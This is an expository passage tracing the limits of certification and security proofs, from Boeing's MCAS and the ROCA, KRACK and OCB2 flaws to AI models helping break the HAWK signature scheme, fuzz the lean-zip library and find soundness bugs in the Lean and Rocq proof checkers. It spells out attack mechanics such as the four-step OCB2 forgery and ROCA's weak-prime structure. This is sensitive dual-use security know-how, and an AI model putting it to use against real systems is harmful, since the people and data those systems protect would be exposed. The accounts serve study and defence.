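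### Three seconds to react

The MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which could make the nose rise too easily when it was already high. Boeing therefore added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

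On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain corrected it, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed again. Indonesia's accident investigators counted more than 20 of these corrections before the pilots lost control.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS switched on by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would notice the nose dropping and start to correct it within about three seconds. Under the certification guidance, a single failure may cause a major hazard but not a catastrophe, so the rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

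The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react in September 2019. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by making the tail surface move on its own, but hadn't simulated the sensor failure that would cause this. In a real failure, the faulty sensor also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews faced several apparent emergencies at once and didn't react as Boeing had assumed. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

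The main gap was therefore a false assumption about people rather than code. The specification was also flawed, since it let MCAS activate repeatedly. Late in development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted.

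After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure for switching off the electric trim. FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China immediately grounded the MAX, and the FAA declared it airworthy the same day. The European Union and many other countries grounded it on 12 March, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

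Regulators elsewhere had usually accepted the FAA's findings about American aircraft, but the European regulator now told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and review other parts of the flight controls. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and activate only once per event. The European regulator did not clear it until January 2021. Congress also ordered the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots respond.

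This case offers more direct evidence of lost trust than any earlier one in this history, because the regulators acted on their loss of trust. They had lost trust in one institution's judgement, so they kept certifying aircraft but did more of the checking themselves.

### Certified chips, weak keys

A certificate can also cover less than buyers suppose. In October 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues announced that chips made by Infineon had been producing weak encryption keys for years. The flaw, which they called ROCA, affected identity cards, security tokens and laptops. Many of the chips held Common Criteria certificates at around EAL5, two levels below the top.

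The keys were for RSA, a system in which the owner secretly picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product. Anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software looked only at numbers of the form

*p = k × M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)*

where M is the product of the first several primes, "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M, and the chip picks k and a at random. A number of this form has no small prime factors, which saves the chip a lot of failed attempts.

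Few primes have this form. If M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12. For 512-bit keys, Infineon set M to the product of the first 39 primes, which left each 256-bit prime with only about 99 bits of randomness. Nemec and colleagues estimated that factoring a 1024-bit key would take 97 days on a single processor core. A 2048-bit key would take about 141 years, but an attacker could split the work among rented machines for $20,000 to $40,000. The attacker could also identify weak keys in advance, because the product of the two primes is public and also leaves one of these few remainders.

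Infineon replied that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified the software, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. But the office's certification reports carried a standard notice that the procedure did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. The evaluators mainly checked whether the chip worked as documented and how well it resisted tampering and leaks. Infineon's method was also proprietary, so outside cryptographers couldn't read it. The researchers got their first hint of it from statistical oddities in large collections of keys.

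The system was certified, but nobody had offered a proof that it was secure. The weakness was in a part that the evaluation did not examine in the relevant way, and a buyer could learn of this gap only by reading the report behind the certificate. Estonia had issued about 750,000 affected identity cards. It suspended the cards' digital certificates in November 2017 and had cardholders switch to a different kind of key.

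### A handshake with a proof

On the day ROCA became public, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium announced KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all Wi-Fi networks. Unlike ROCA, KRACK targeted a protocol that had a security proof. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues had proved that WPA2's handshake, the exchange in which a laptop and an access point agree on a fresh key, keeps the key secret and assures each side that it is dealing with the other.

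The handshake has four messages. After the third, the laptop installs the key and starts encrypting. It numbers its packets so that each one is encrypted with a different stream of random-looking bits. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. Many devices responded by reinstalling the same key, which also reset the packet counter. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

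The laptop then encrypted two packets, P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub>, with the same stream K. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining anything with itself gives zero, so the stream cancels out:

*C<sub>1</sub> ⊕ C<sub>2</sub> = (P<sub>1</sub> ⊕ K) ⊕ (P<sub>2</sub> ⊕ K) = P<sub>1</sub> ⊕ P<sub>2</sub>*

An attacker who can guess the first packet, which is often easy, can read the second.

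The attacker never learns the key, and the two devices still authenticate each other correctly, so everything that He and colleagues proved remains true during the attack. Their model had no step for installing the key. The encryption method also had a security proof, but it assumed that packet numbers never repeat under the same key, and nobody had proved that the handshake would ensure this. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote at the time that people had looked closely at each component in isolation, but apparently not at the two connected together (quoted in *How do people find bugs?*, a 2020 blog post). He thought machines should verify protocols, preferably along with the code that implements them.

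The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body that certifies Wi-Fi products, said that software updates could fix the KRACK flaw, and it added a test for the flaw to its certification programme. Verification researchers evidently still saw value in proofs after KRACK, and they responded with one that covered more of the system. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger modelled the handshake together with key installation and encryption, and used an automated prover to show that the repaired protocol resists attacks of this kind.

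### What "provably secure" means

Cryptographers call a scheme provably secure if they have shown that breaking it would solve some problem believed to be hard. They do this with a reduction, a recipe that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of the problem:

*If someone can break scheme S in time t, then someone can solve problem H in time t × c.*

If nobody can solve H in time ct, nobody can break S in time t. The factor c is how many times longer it takes to solve H by converting an attack on S than to run the attack itself. Suppose the best known way of solving H takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps. If c is 1, the theorem rules out any attack that takes fewer than 2<sup>128</sup> steps, but if c is 2<sup>40</sup>, it rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2<sup>88</sup>.

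Nobody has proved that the problems behind today's public-key cryptography are hard. Researchers believe they are because many people have tried to solve them and failed. A provably secure scheme can therefore be broken by a better algorithm for the problem it relies on, even if its proof is correct. Security proofs are also occasionally wrong.

### A forgery in four steps

OCB2 is a method for encrypting messages with a block cipher, which on its own scrambles only a short block of bits. It also attaches a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 with a proof that nobody can forge a message as long as the block cipher is secure. It became part of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19772, in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker could forge a message after seeing a single encrypted one.

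Write E for the block cipher. OCB2 disguises each block with a mask, which is a multiple of a secret value L that changes with every message. The multiples follow a special arithmetic in which 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L. Let *len* be the block that encodes the length of one full block. OCB2 encrypts a message of two full blocks, M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub>, as

*C<sub>1</sub> = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M<sub>1</sub>)*

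*C<sub>2</sub> = M<sub>2</sub> ⊕ E(4L ⊕ len)*

The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message whose first block is *len*. The attacker then sends the receiver a new message with only one encrypted block, C<sub>1</sub> ⊕ len, and the tag M<sub>2</sub> ⊕ C<sub>2</sub>.

1. The only block is also the last one, so the receiver computes E(2L ⊕ len). Because M<sub>1</sub> was *len*, this equals C<sub>1</sub> ⊕ 2L.
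2. Combining that with the encrypted block gives the message 2L ⊕ len.
3. The correct tag for this message is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len), which is E(4L ⊕ len).
4. By the second formula above, E(4L ⊕ len) is M<sub>2</sub> ⊕ C<sub>2</sub>, the tag that the attacker sent.

The receiver accepts the forgery. The attack works even if the cipher is as strong as the theorem assumes, so the theorem is false. OCB2 applies the mask both before and after E for most blocks, but only before E for the last one. The proof relied on an earlier result that holds only if no mask is used in both of these ways, and nobody noticed the error for fourteen years. The forgery uses the mask 2L in both ways, first when the sender encrypts and then when the receiver decrypts.

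Other researchers soon extended the attack to decrypting messages. The ISO committee advised people to stop using OCB2 and dropped it from the 2020 edition of the standard. OCB1 and OCB3, which use masks differently, were unaffected. The paper on the combined attacks lists several other provably secure schemes with mistaken proofs and calls for people to verify such proofs more actively.

### Koblitz, Menezes and the word "proof"

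The mathematicians Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes had already criticized proofs like these in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, published in 2007 and circulated since 2004. They accepted reductions but objected to cryptographers presenting them as proofs of security, and preferred to call them arguments. Converting an attack on the system into a solution to the underlying problem was sometimes so inefficient that the theorem offered no assurance at the key sizes people used.

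They also pointed to mistakes. The best known concerned OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA that Bellare and Rogaway introduced in 1994. OAEP was already in industry standards when Victor Shoup re-examined its proof in 2001. He found that the original paper validly proved one technical property, then claimed without proof that this property gives security against the strongest kind of attack. It doesn't in general, though other researchers soon found a separate proof for OAEP with RSA. Much as with VIPER, a sound theorem was used to support a larger claim that it didn't prove.

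In an essay the same year for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Koblitz described a worse case. In 2005, Hugo Krawczyk had published HMQV, a variant of an older key agreement protocol called MQV. HMQV came with a security proof, which led Krawczyk to drop a check on incoming public keys that MQV used. Menezes found an error in the proof and showed that without the check an attacker could recover a user's private key. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted this kind of harm in 1979 but had no disaster to cite as an example. HMQV nearly became one, but Menezes published his attack before the protocol was widely used.

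Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, had replied to the circulated version in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer the claim that theorems and proofs have limited relevance to cryptography. He thought Koblitz and Menezes misunderstood the purpose of the theoretical work. Researchers use rigorous definitions and reductions to find out what they are relying on, and the fact that some readers overestimate what a theorem proves is no reason to stop proving theorems. The *Notices* also printed several indignant letters from cryptographers. Krawczyk had a good point, because trying to prove his protocol secure had led him to find real weaknesses in MQV, which had been in use without any proof.

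Both sides were largely right, because they were mostly talking about different things. Koblitz and Menezes were right that "provably secure" misleads people who don't know it is conditional, and that cryptographers checked proofs less carefully than the word suggests. The attack on OCB2 later confirmed this. But none of their examples shows that schemes without proofs do better. Inoue and Minematsu found the attack by examining where OCB2's proof diverged from the actual scheme, which they couldn't have done for a scheme without a proof.

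### HAWK loses 42 bits

HAWK is a digital signature scheme submitted to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was looking for signatures that would survive attacks by quantum computers. It relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A HAWK lattice is a rotated square grid, and the public key is a scrambled description of it. Anyone who finds the rotation has the private key.

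HAWK also had a security theorem. In a set of slides, Pulles, one of its designers, states that anyone who can forge a signature can solve a problem called "one more SVP", which roughly means finding a new short vector in the lattice after seeing many others. He also notes that, under the definition in the first submission, the vector (1, 0) was a solution. The reduction was valid, but it showed only that forging a signature is at least as hard as solving a trivial problem.

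When NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in 2026, it warned that the primary challenge would be to understand HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" more fully, according to *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion on NIST's public forum. In its report on the second round, NIST had encouraged more work on the rotation problem and noted that earlier attacks on similar problems did not seem to apply.

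Two months later one did. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that an attacker could use a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice to recover the key, but they knew of no efficient way to find one and wrote that HAWK's security was unaffected. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry that works, in about 60 hours and at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who ran the search knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. One of the model's agents abandoned the key idea as infeasible before a second agent got it to work.

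*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, describes an attack that finds the symmetry by searching for the shortest vectors in a smaller lattice, which anyone can compute from the public key. Such searches get exponentially harder as the dimension grows, and the attack roughly halves the dimension.

| Version | Earlier estimate of the cost | New estimate |
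|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> |
| HAWK-1024 | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> |

An attack on HAWK-512 now takes about 2<sup>108</sup> operations, about four trillion times fewer than before. That is still far too many to carry out, but HAWK-512 was supposed to be as hard to break as the standard cipher AES-128, which NIST puts at about 2<sup>143</sup>. Straznickas and Weis recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, in a few hours on one server.

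Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and the HAWK team confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026). Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security. But the larger keys would have removed most of its efficiency, which was its main attraction.

The attack did not disprove the theorem about forgery. Someone who has the private key can forge signatures and so, by the theorem, can also solve "one more SVP". The mistake was in an estimate of how hard it is to find the key. The attack paper includes its own reduction, showing that finding the key is no harder than a manageable number of searches in the smaller dimension. Koblitz and Menezes could fairly cite HAWK as a case where the assumption mattered much more than the proof. Goldreich's side could reply that careful analysis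 had identified the doubtful assumptions, and that NIST had asked people to test them before anyone used the scheme.

Universiteit Leiden (2026), where some of the earlier work took place, described attempts to break a signature scheme as a normal part of research. Van Gent thought in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing. The attack mostly combined known tools, which worried Green more than a brilliant new idea would have. He suspects that too few people have ever worked on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, including the old ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

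### Weaknesses without a name

HAWK had never protected anyone's data, but on 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, but they are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

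Weaknesses in the mathematics, as opposed to the code, most likely mean that some problem is easier to solve than cryptographers believed, as happened with HAWK. Theorems that assume the problem is hard would still be valid, so this would not be a broken proof, but they would no longer give anyone a reason to trust the schemes. This is itself an inference. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some guesses from that week. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the wording of an official notice that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap.

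The public could also confuse this result with a different one. On 30 November Anthropic had published a quantum attack on some of the structured lattices that the new standards use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack matters for how security grows as the lattices get larger. Against the current standards, it would take vastly more computation than known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Other findings in the same work strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

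Within six days, people heard that AI had found an attack on the new cryptography, that they should hurry to adopt the new cryptography, and that there was no immediate threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and an American official told people they didn't need to hoard food. These reactions show alarm about particular systems, but it is much too soon to tell whether anyone has lost faith in cryptographic proof.

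Specialists mostly treated the news as a reason for more testing. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argued that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, not just from the absence of known attacks. She helped found the theory of provable security, yet she bases confidence on scrutiny without appealing to proofs. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

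CIRG recommends systems whose owners can replace a scheme quickly, and hybrids that combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations. An attacker has to break both halves of a well-built hybrid. If each half has an independent 2% chance of being broken in the next decade, the chance that both are broken is 0.04%. But independence is also an assumption, and the rating agencies got a similar one badly wrong. The same AI models are now searching for weaknesses in both kinds of mathematics, so the true figure is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

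## Where are the bugs in machine-verified software and its proof checkers?

The proofs for OCB2 and HMQV each contained a mistake that people missed when checking by hand. Machine checking should prevent this. Since 2011, several researchers have tested how much it helps by attacking verified software and recording what broke. In 2026, people also began using AI models to attack the proof checkers themselves.

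### Eleven compilers and a lot of random programs

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can turn a correct program into an incorrect one without warning. CompCert is a compiler for the C language with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve what the program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ten ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

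Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so the team compiled each one with several compilers and compared the output. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if every program has a single correct result. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets the compiler choose in 52 other situations, so Csmith has to write programs whose results don't depend on any of them.

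Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC, one of the most widely used, accounted for 79 of the bugs, and its developers considered 25 of those serious enough to hold up a release.

CompCert had far fewer bugs, and they were in different places. Six made it silently produce wrong code, and all six were in the unverified front end, the part that reads the source code. In one case, the compiled program evaluated −1 as greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1.

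Two more came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction holds a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but the description left out this limit of the hardware, so CompCert generated an instruction containing −44,432. This did little harm because a later tool rejected the impossible instruction, as CompCert's developers had expected. Yang and colleagues also mention a handful of crashes.

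Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested. These stages rearrange a program to make it faster. In CompCert they had proofs, and Csmith found no errors in them in about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer responded to the bugs in its front end by extending the proof to cover some of the code responsible.

Regehr, who had worked on Csmith, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1. CompCert produced no wrong code. But GCC failed only once in the first million and not at all in the second, so an ordinary compiler had become almost as reliable on programs like these, presumably partly because developers had fixed most of the GCC bugs that Csmith found.

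A clean run of a million tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a compiler mistranslated three random programs in every million, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing:

*(1 − 3/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 5%*

The tests can't rule out an error rate of one or two in a million, and they didn't cover features that Csmith never used, which in 2011 included strings and floating-point numbers. The proof covers every program within its scope, so it complements the tests well.

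### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers. The copies have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes, and the protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, deliberately disrupted the network and file system, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

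They found 16 bugs. None was in a protocol, although they worked for more than eight months and specifically searched for protocol errors.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out one request twice |
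| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Most were ordinary programming errors in unproved code. Verdi's server, for instance, crashed when it received only part of a request, because its code handled only requests that arrived in one piece. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no bugs of this kind.

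One of the 11 bugs, unlike the others, caused a crash in verified code. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed while working out what to send it. The code behaved as proved, but the proof falsely assumed unlimited memory. Chapar's developers similarly defended their own system, saying that its guarantee holds if the network behaves as the model requires. But Chapar's shim layer used a network protocol that can lose and duplicate messages, so the code needed repair even if the theorem was correct.

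The specification bugs caused no wrong behaviour when Fonseca and colleagues found them, but they showed that the proofs would have missed such behaviour. IronFleet contained code to recognise repeated requests, so that a counter told once to add one would go up by one even if the message arrived twice. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification left this property out and did not consider it part of what they had promised, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. In Chapar, a check in a sample program tested something that was always true.

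The bugs in the verification tools are the most alarming. IronFleet's build tool read only the prover's first message, so it missed a later one about a crash and reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. This could happen in practice, because the prover supplied with IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made it crash. The third bug made another tool report success if the user interrupted it. All three count as checker bugs, although none was in the core that reasons about proofs.

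The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, with at least one in each system. The totals aren't comparable, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many real users. But it's still impressive that the verified systems had no protocol bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues use redundancy to explain why verified components have fewer bugs than unverified shim code. A verified component can violate a proved property only if its code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains a matching one, whereas a single mistake in shim code is enough to cause a bug. Matching mistakes do happen, as when Intel's engineers reused an old design together with its old specification.

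The bugs were also concentrated in the interfaces between verified and unverified parts, which typically ran to a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs depended on. The researchers built tests for these interfaces that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A compression library by ten AI agents

CompCert and the distributed systems took experts years to build. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The result, lean-zip, comes with this central theorem:

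*For any data smaller than one gigabyte, and any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original data.*

This is a good specification for a compression library, but it is incomplete, because a pair of routines that copy their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Lean-zip's proofs cover more than this theorem, and the code also passed zlib's own tests, as de Moura (2026) noted in his slides *Lean*.

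In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, a programming-languages researcher, described an attack on the library in a blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!). Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation because the AI model Claude might give up early if it knew the code had been verified. Claude then set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software altered inputs to make it fail. They made 105,823,818 attempts in about 19 hours, while other tools checked for memory errors.

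These attempts found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code. Claude, still unaware of the proofs, called it one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed. The attempts did find two bugs elsewhere.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. If a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the computed size wrapped round to a small number. The runtime then reserved far too little space, and the program could write data past the end of it. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

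The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. An archive states how large its contents are, and the archive reader used that size without checking it. A tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash, whereas the standard unzip program checks the size first. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader. Both bugs were therefore in unproved code, one inside the library and one beneath it.

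The 106 million attempts are good evidence about memory faults, which this kind of verification should prevent, but weaker evidence about rare wrong answers. The Pentium's division bug appeared about once in 9 billion random divisions, so 106 million random divisions would have had roughly a 1% chance of exposing it. Fuzzers choose inputs more effectively than random testing does, but they mostly detect crashes, and a wrong result needn't cause one.

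### Did the headline mislead people?

Gopinathan's title annoyed many readers. In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), one commenter pointed out that the post reported no errors in the proved code, and several called the title clickbait. A reply that appears to be Gopinathan's argued that it was fair to judge the whole program. It said that someone who lost all their bitcoins to a memory bug would not be consoled to hear that the bug was in the runtime, especially if the seller had advertised the software as verified and free of bugs. A critic answered that the title strongly suggested a flaw in the proof.

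The title misled some people. One commenter had expected a bug in Lean's kernel. Another complained about the headline but praised the discovery of bugs in the "Lean kernel implementation", though the bug was in the runtime. Others used the post to argue that nobody can prove a program correct. But some read past the title and concluded that the experiment was a win for verification. We can't tell from a comment thread which reaction was typical.

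The promotion of lean-zip had the same weakness. De Moura's slides stated that AI had "proved the code correct", and an announcement quoted in the discussion read: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." But the theorem excludes inputs of a gigabyte or more. As one commenter observed, it also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles data that the compressor didn't produce, which is what an attacker would send. The headline and the announcement both blurred the difference between the proved routines and the whole library, though Gopinathan's post went on to explain it.

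People also disagreed about whether a bug in Lean's runtime matters to anyone. A critic thought nobody ran compiled Lean programs in production. The reply cited SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses to protect people's privacy in shared data. But according to a June talk (Lean, 2026), the deployed version of SampCert doesn't go through Lean's compiler, so it probably never contained the faulty function. The critic seems to have been nearly right about production software, but later events showed that a runtime bug can also threaten proofs.

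### Why a small kernel should be enough

Search programs and, increasingly, AI models produce large machine-checked proofs, and they make plenty of mistakes. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel checks every step of a proof against the rules of the logic, whatever produced it. A bug in a search program can waste a user's time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted if the kernel works. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel, which can be very small. The kernel of HOL Light, a relative of the proof assistant Cohn used on VIPER, has about 500 lines, according to a discussion on Hacker News.

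As a second defence, users can check their proofs with another, independently written kernel. If each kernel has a one in a thousand chance of accepting an accidentally invalid proof, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is one in a million.

That calculation doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker who knows one flaw in each checker can write a proof that exploits both, and it will pass however different the flaws are. Until recently, finding even one such flaw took rare expertise and patience, and there was little reason to try, but AI models have made the search much easier.

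### The Collatz conjecture, briefly refuted

In March 2026, people using Claude found seven separate ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, the system experts had used to verify CompCert, Verdi and Chapar. Any one of them defeats a checker, because every statement can be proved from a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect the procedure that Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

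Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture for nearly a century. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another language.

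On 28 July Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a falsehood. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Lean's normal interface would have caught the error, so a mathematician was unlikely to run into it by accident, but a program could send such a definition straight to the kernel. The recommended checking procedure did not protect against the bug this time.

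Accounts differ on whether nanoda had the same bug. A security advisory by Brossard (2026), *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, treats nanoda's acceptance of the disproof as evidence that rechecking did not protect against this flaw. The release notes from Lean (2026) state that nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which had been reported and only recently fixed. De Moura's account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, adds that the disproof passed a week-old version of nanoda and that the latest version would have rejected it.

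Multiplying probabilities gives no protection against this kind of combined attack. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced together because AI models had recently become good enough to find them.

### De Moura and Paulson respond

De Moura's team had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean dates the repaired release to the same day. In an advisory on 2 August, Brossard told users that no stable release had the fix yet. The quick repair limited further damage, but the bug had existed long before the report.

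In a comment that Brossard quotes, de Moura wrote, "This is going to keep happening," because AI models are so good at exploiting soundness bugs. Lean's developers promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

Paulson, who helped to create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, responded in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic. He said he wasn't gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and might have another. He criticized the design of Lean and Rocq, whose kernels handle complicated kinds of definition directly. Systems like HOL Light and Isabelle use code outside the kernel to build these definitions from simpler rules, and a mistake in that code can't make a false theorem pass.

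Lean's July bug fits this criticism because it was in the handling of such definitions. Commenters on Paulson's post replied that people who use Lean and Rocq often want their proofs to contain programs they can run, and that putting more into the kernel makes this easier. The number of bugs found in 2026 doesn't show which design is safer, because Lean attracts far more attention than its rivals, so attackers are more likely to find its bugs.

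### The bug that both checkers shared

De Moura was soon proved right. On 21 August, Lean (2026) released fixes for several more ways to prove a falsehood. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported one of them using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it, both of which Nanoda caught.

Another false proof did get past nanoda. It and the official kernel seem to have shared a flaw, although Lean's developers believed that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have it. In July, lean4lean had the Collatz bug because it had copied part of the official kernel's approach, while an up-to-date nanoda did not have the bug. Checkers written by different people can still share ideas, so their independence is a matter of degree.

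A third fault was in Lean's runtime. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use it to corrupt the official kernel's memory and potentially get a falsehood accepted. In April, one commenter on Gopinathan's post was fairly sure that a runtime bug could do this, while others played the bug down because it wasn't in the kernel. This third fault didn't affect checkers that didn't use Lean's runtime.

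By late November, Lean was running a public comparison of some three dozen checkers, including ones written in COBOL and Fortran. The tests consist of 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel, in version 4.35.0, judges all of them correctly, as do several independent checkers. The valid proofs include Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the recent work on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. More than two dozen checkers accept the fluid-flow proofs. Lean4lean rejects them, which the comparison counts as a mistake.

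The bugs of July and August therefore give no reason to doubt these results. A soundness bug affects a theorem only if its proof relies on the bug, and a proof that the repaired kernel accepts does not rely on it. New bugs may still turn up, but a false proof would now have to pass checks by many different programs. Results that nobody has rechecked since the repairs deserve a little more caution, particularly if they came from a source with a reason to cheat.

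### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It shows what looked like another disaster, in which Lean appeared to accept a very short proof of a theorem whose full formal version, announced by Anthropic, takes 13 million lines.

The company stressed that this was not a kernel bug. Lean lets users prove a statement by compiling a program, running it and trusting the answer. In an extreme case, the compiled version of one function that extracts part of a text returned the whole text, while the function's mathematical definition gave an empty result. A user could prove both results, and from that contradiction prove anything.

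Anyone who uses this shortcut adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. When a user asks Lean what a theorem depends on, it lists an extra axiom for the compiled calculation, so a reader who checked the list would have seen that the bogus proof wasn't a normal one. The gap is in an unproved part, as was the bug in lean-zip's runtime.

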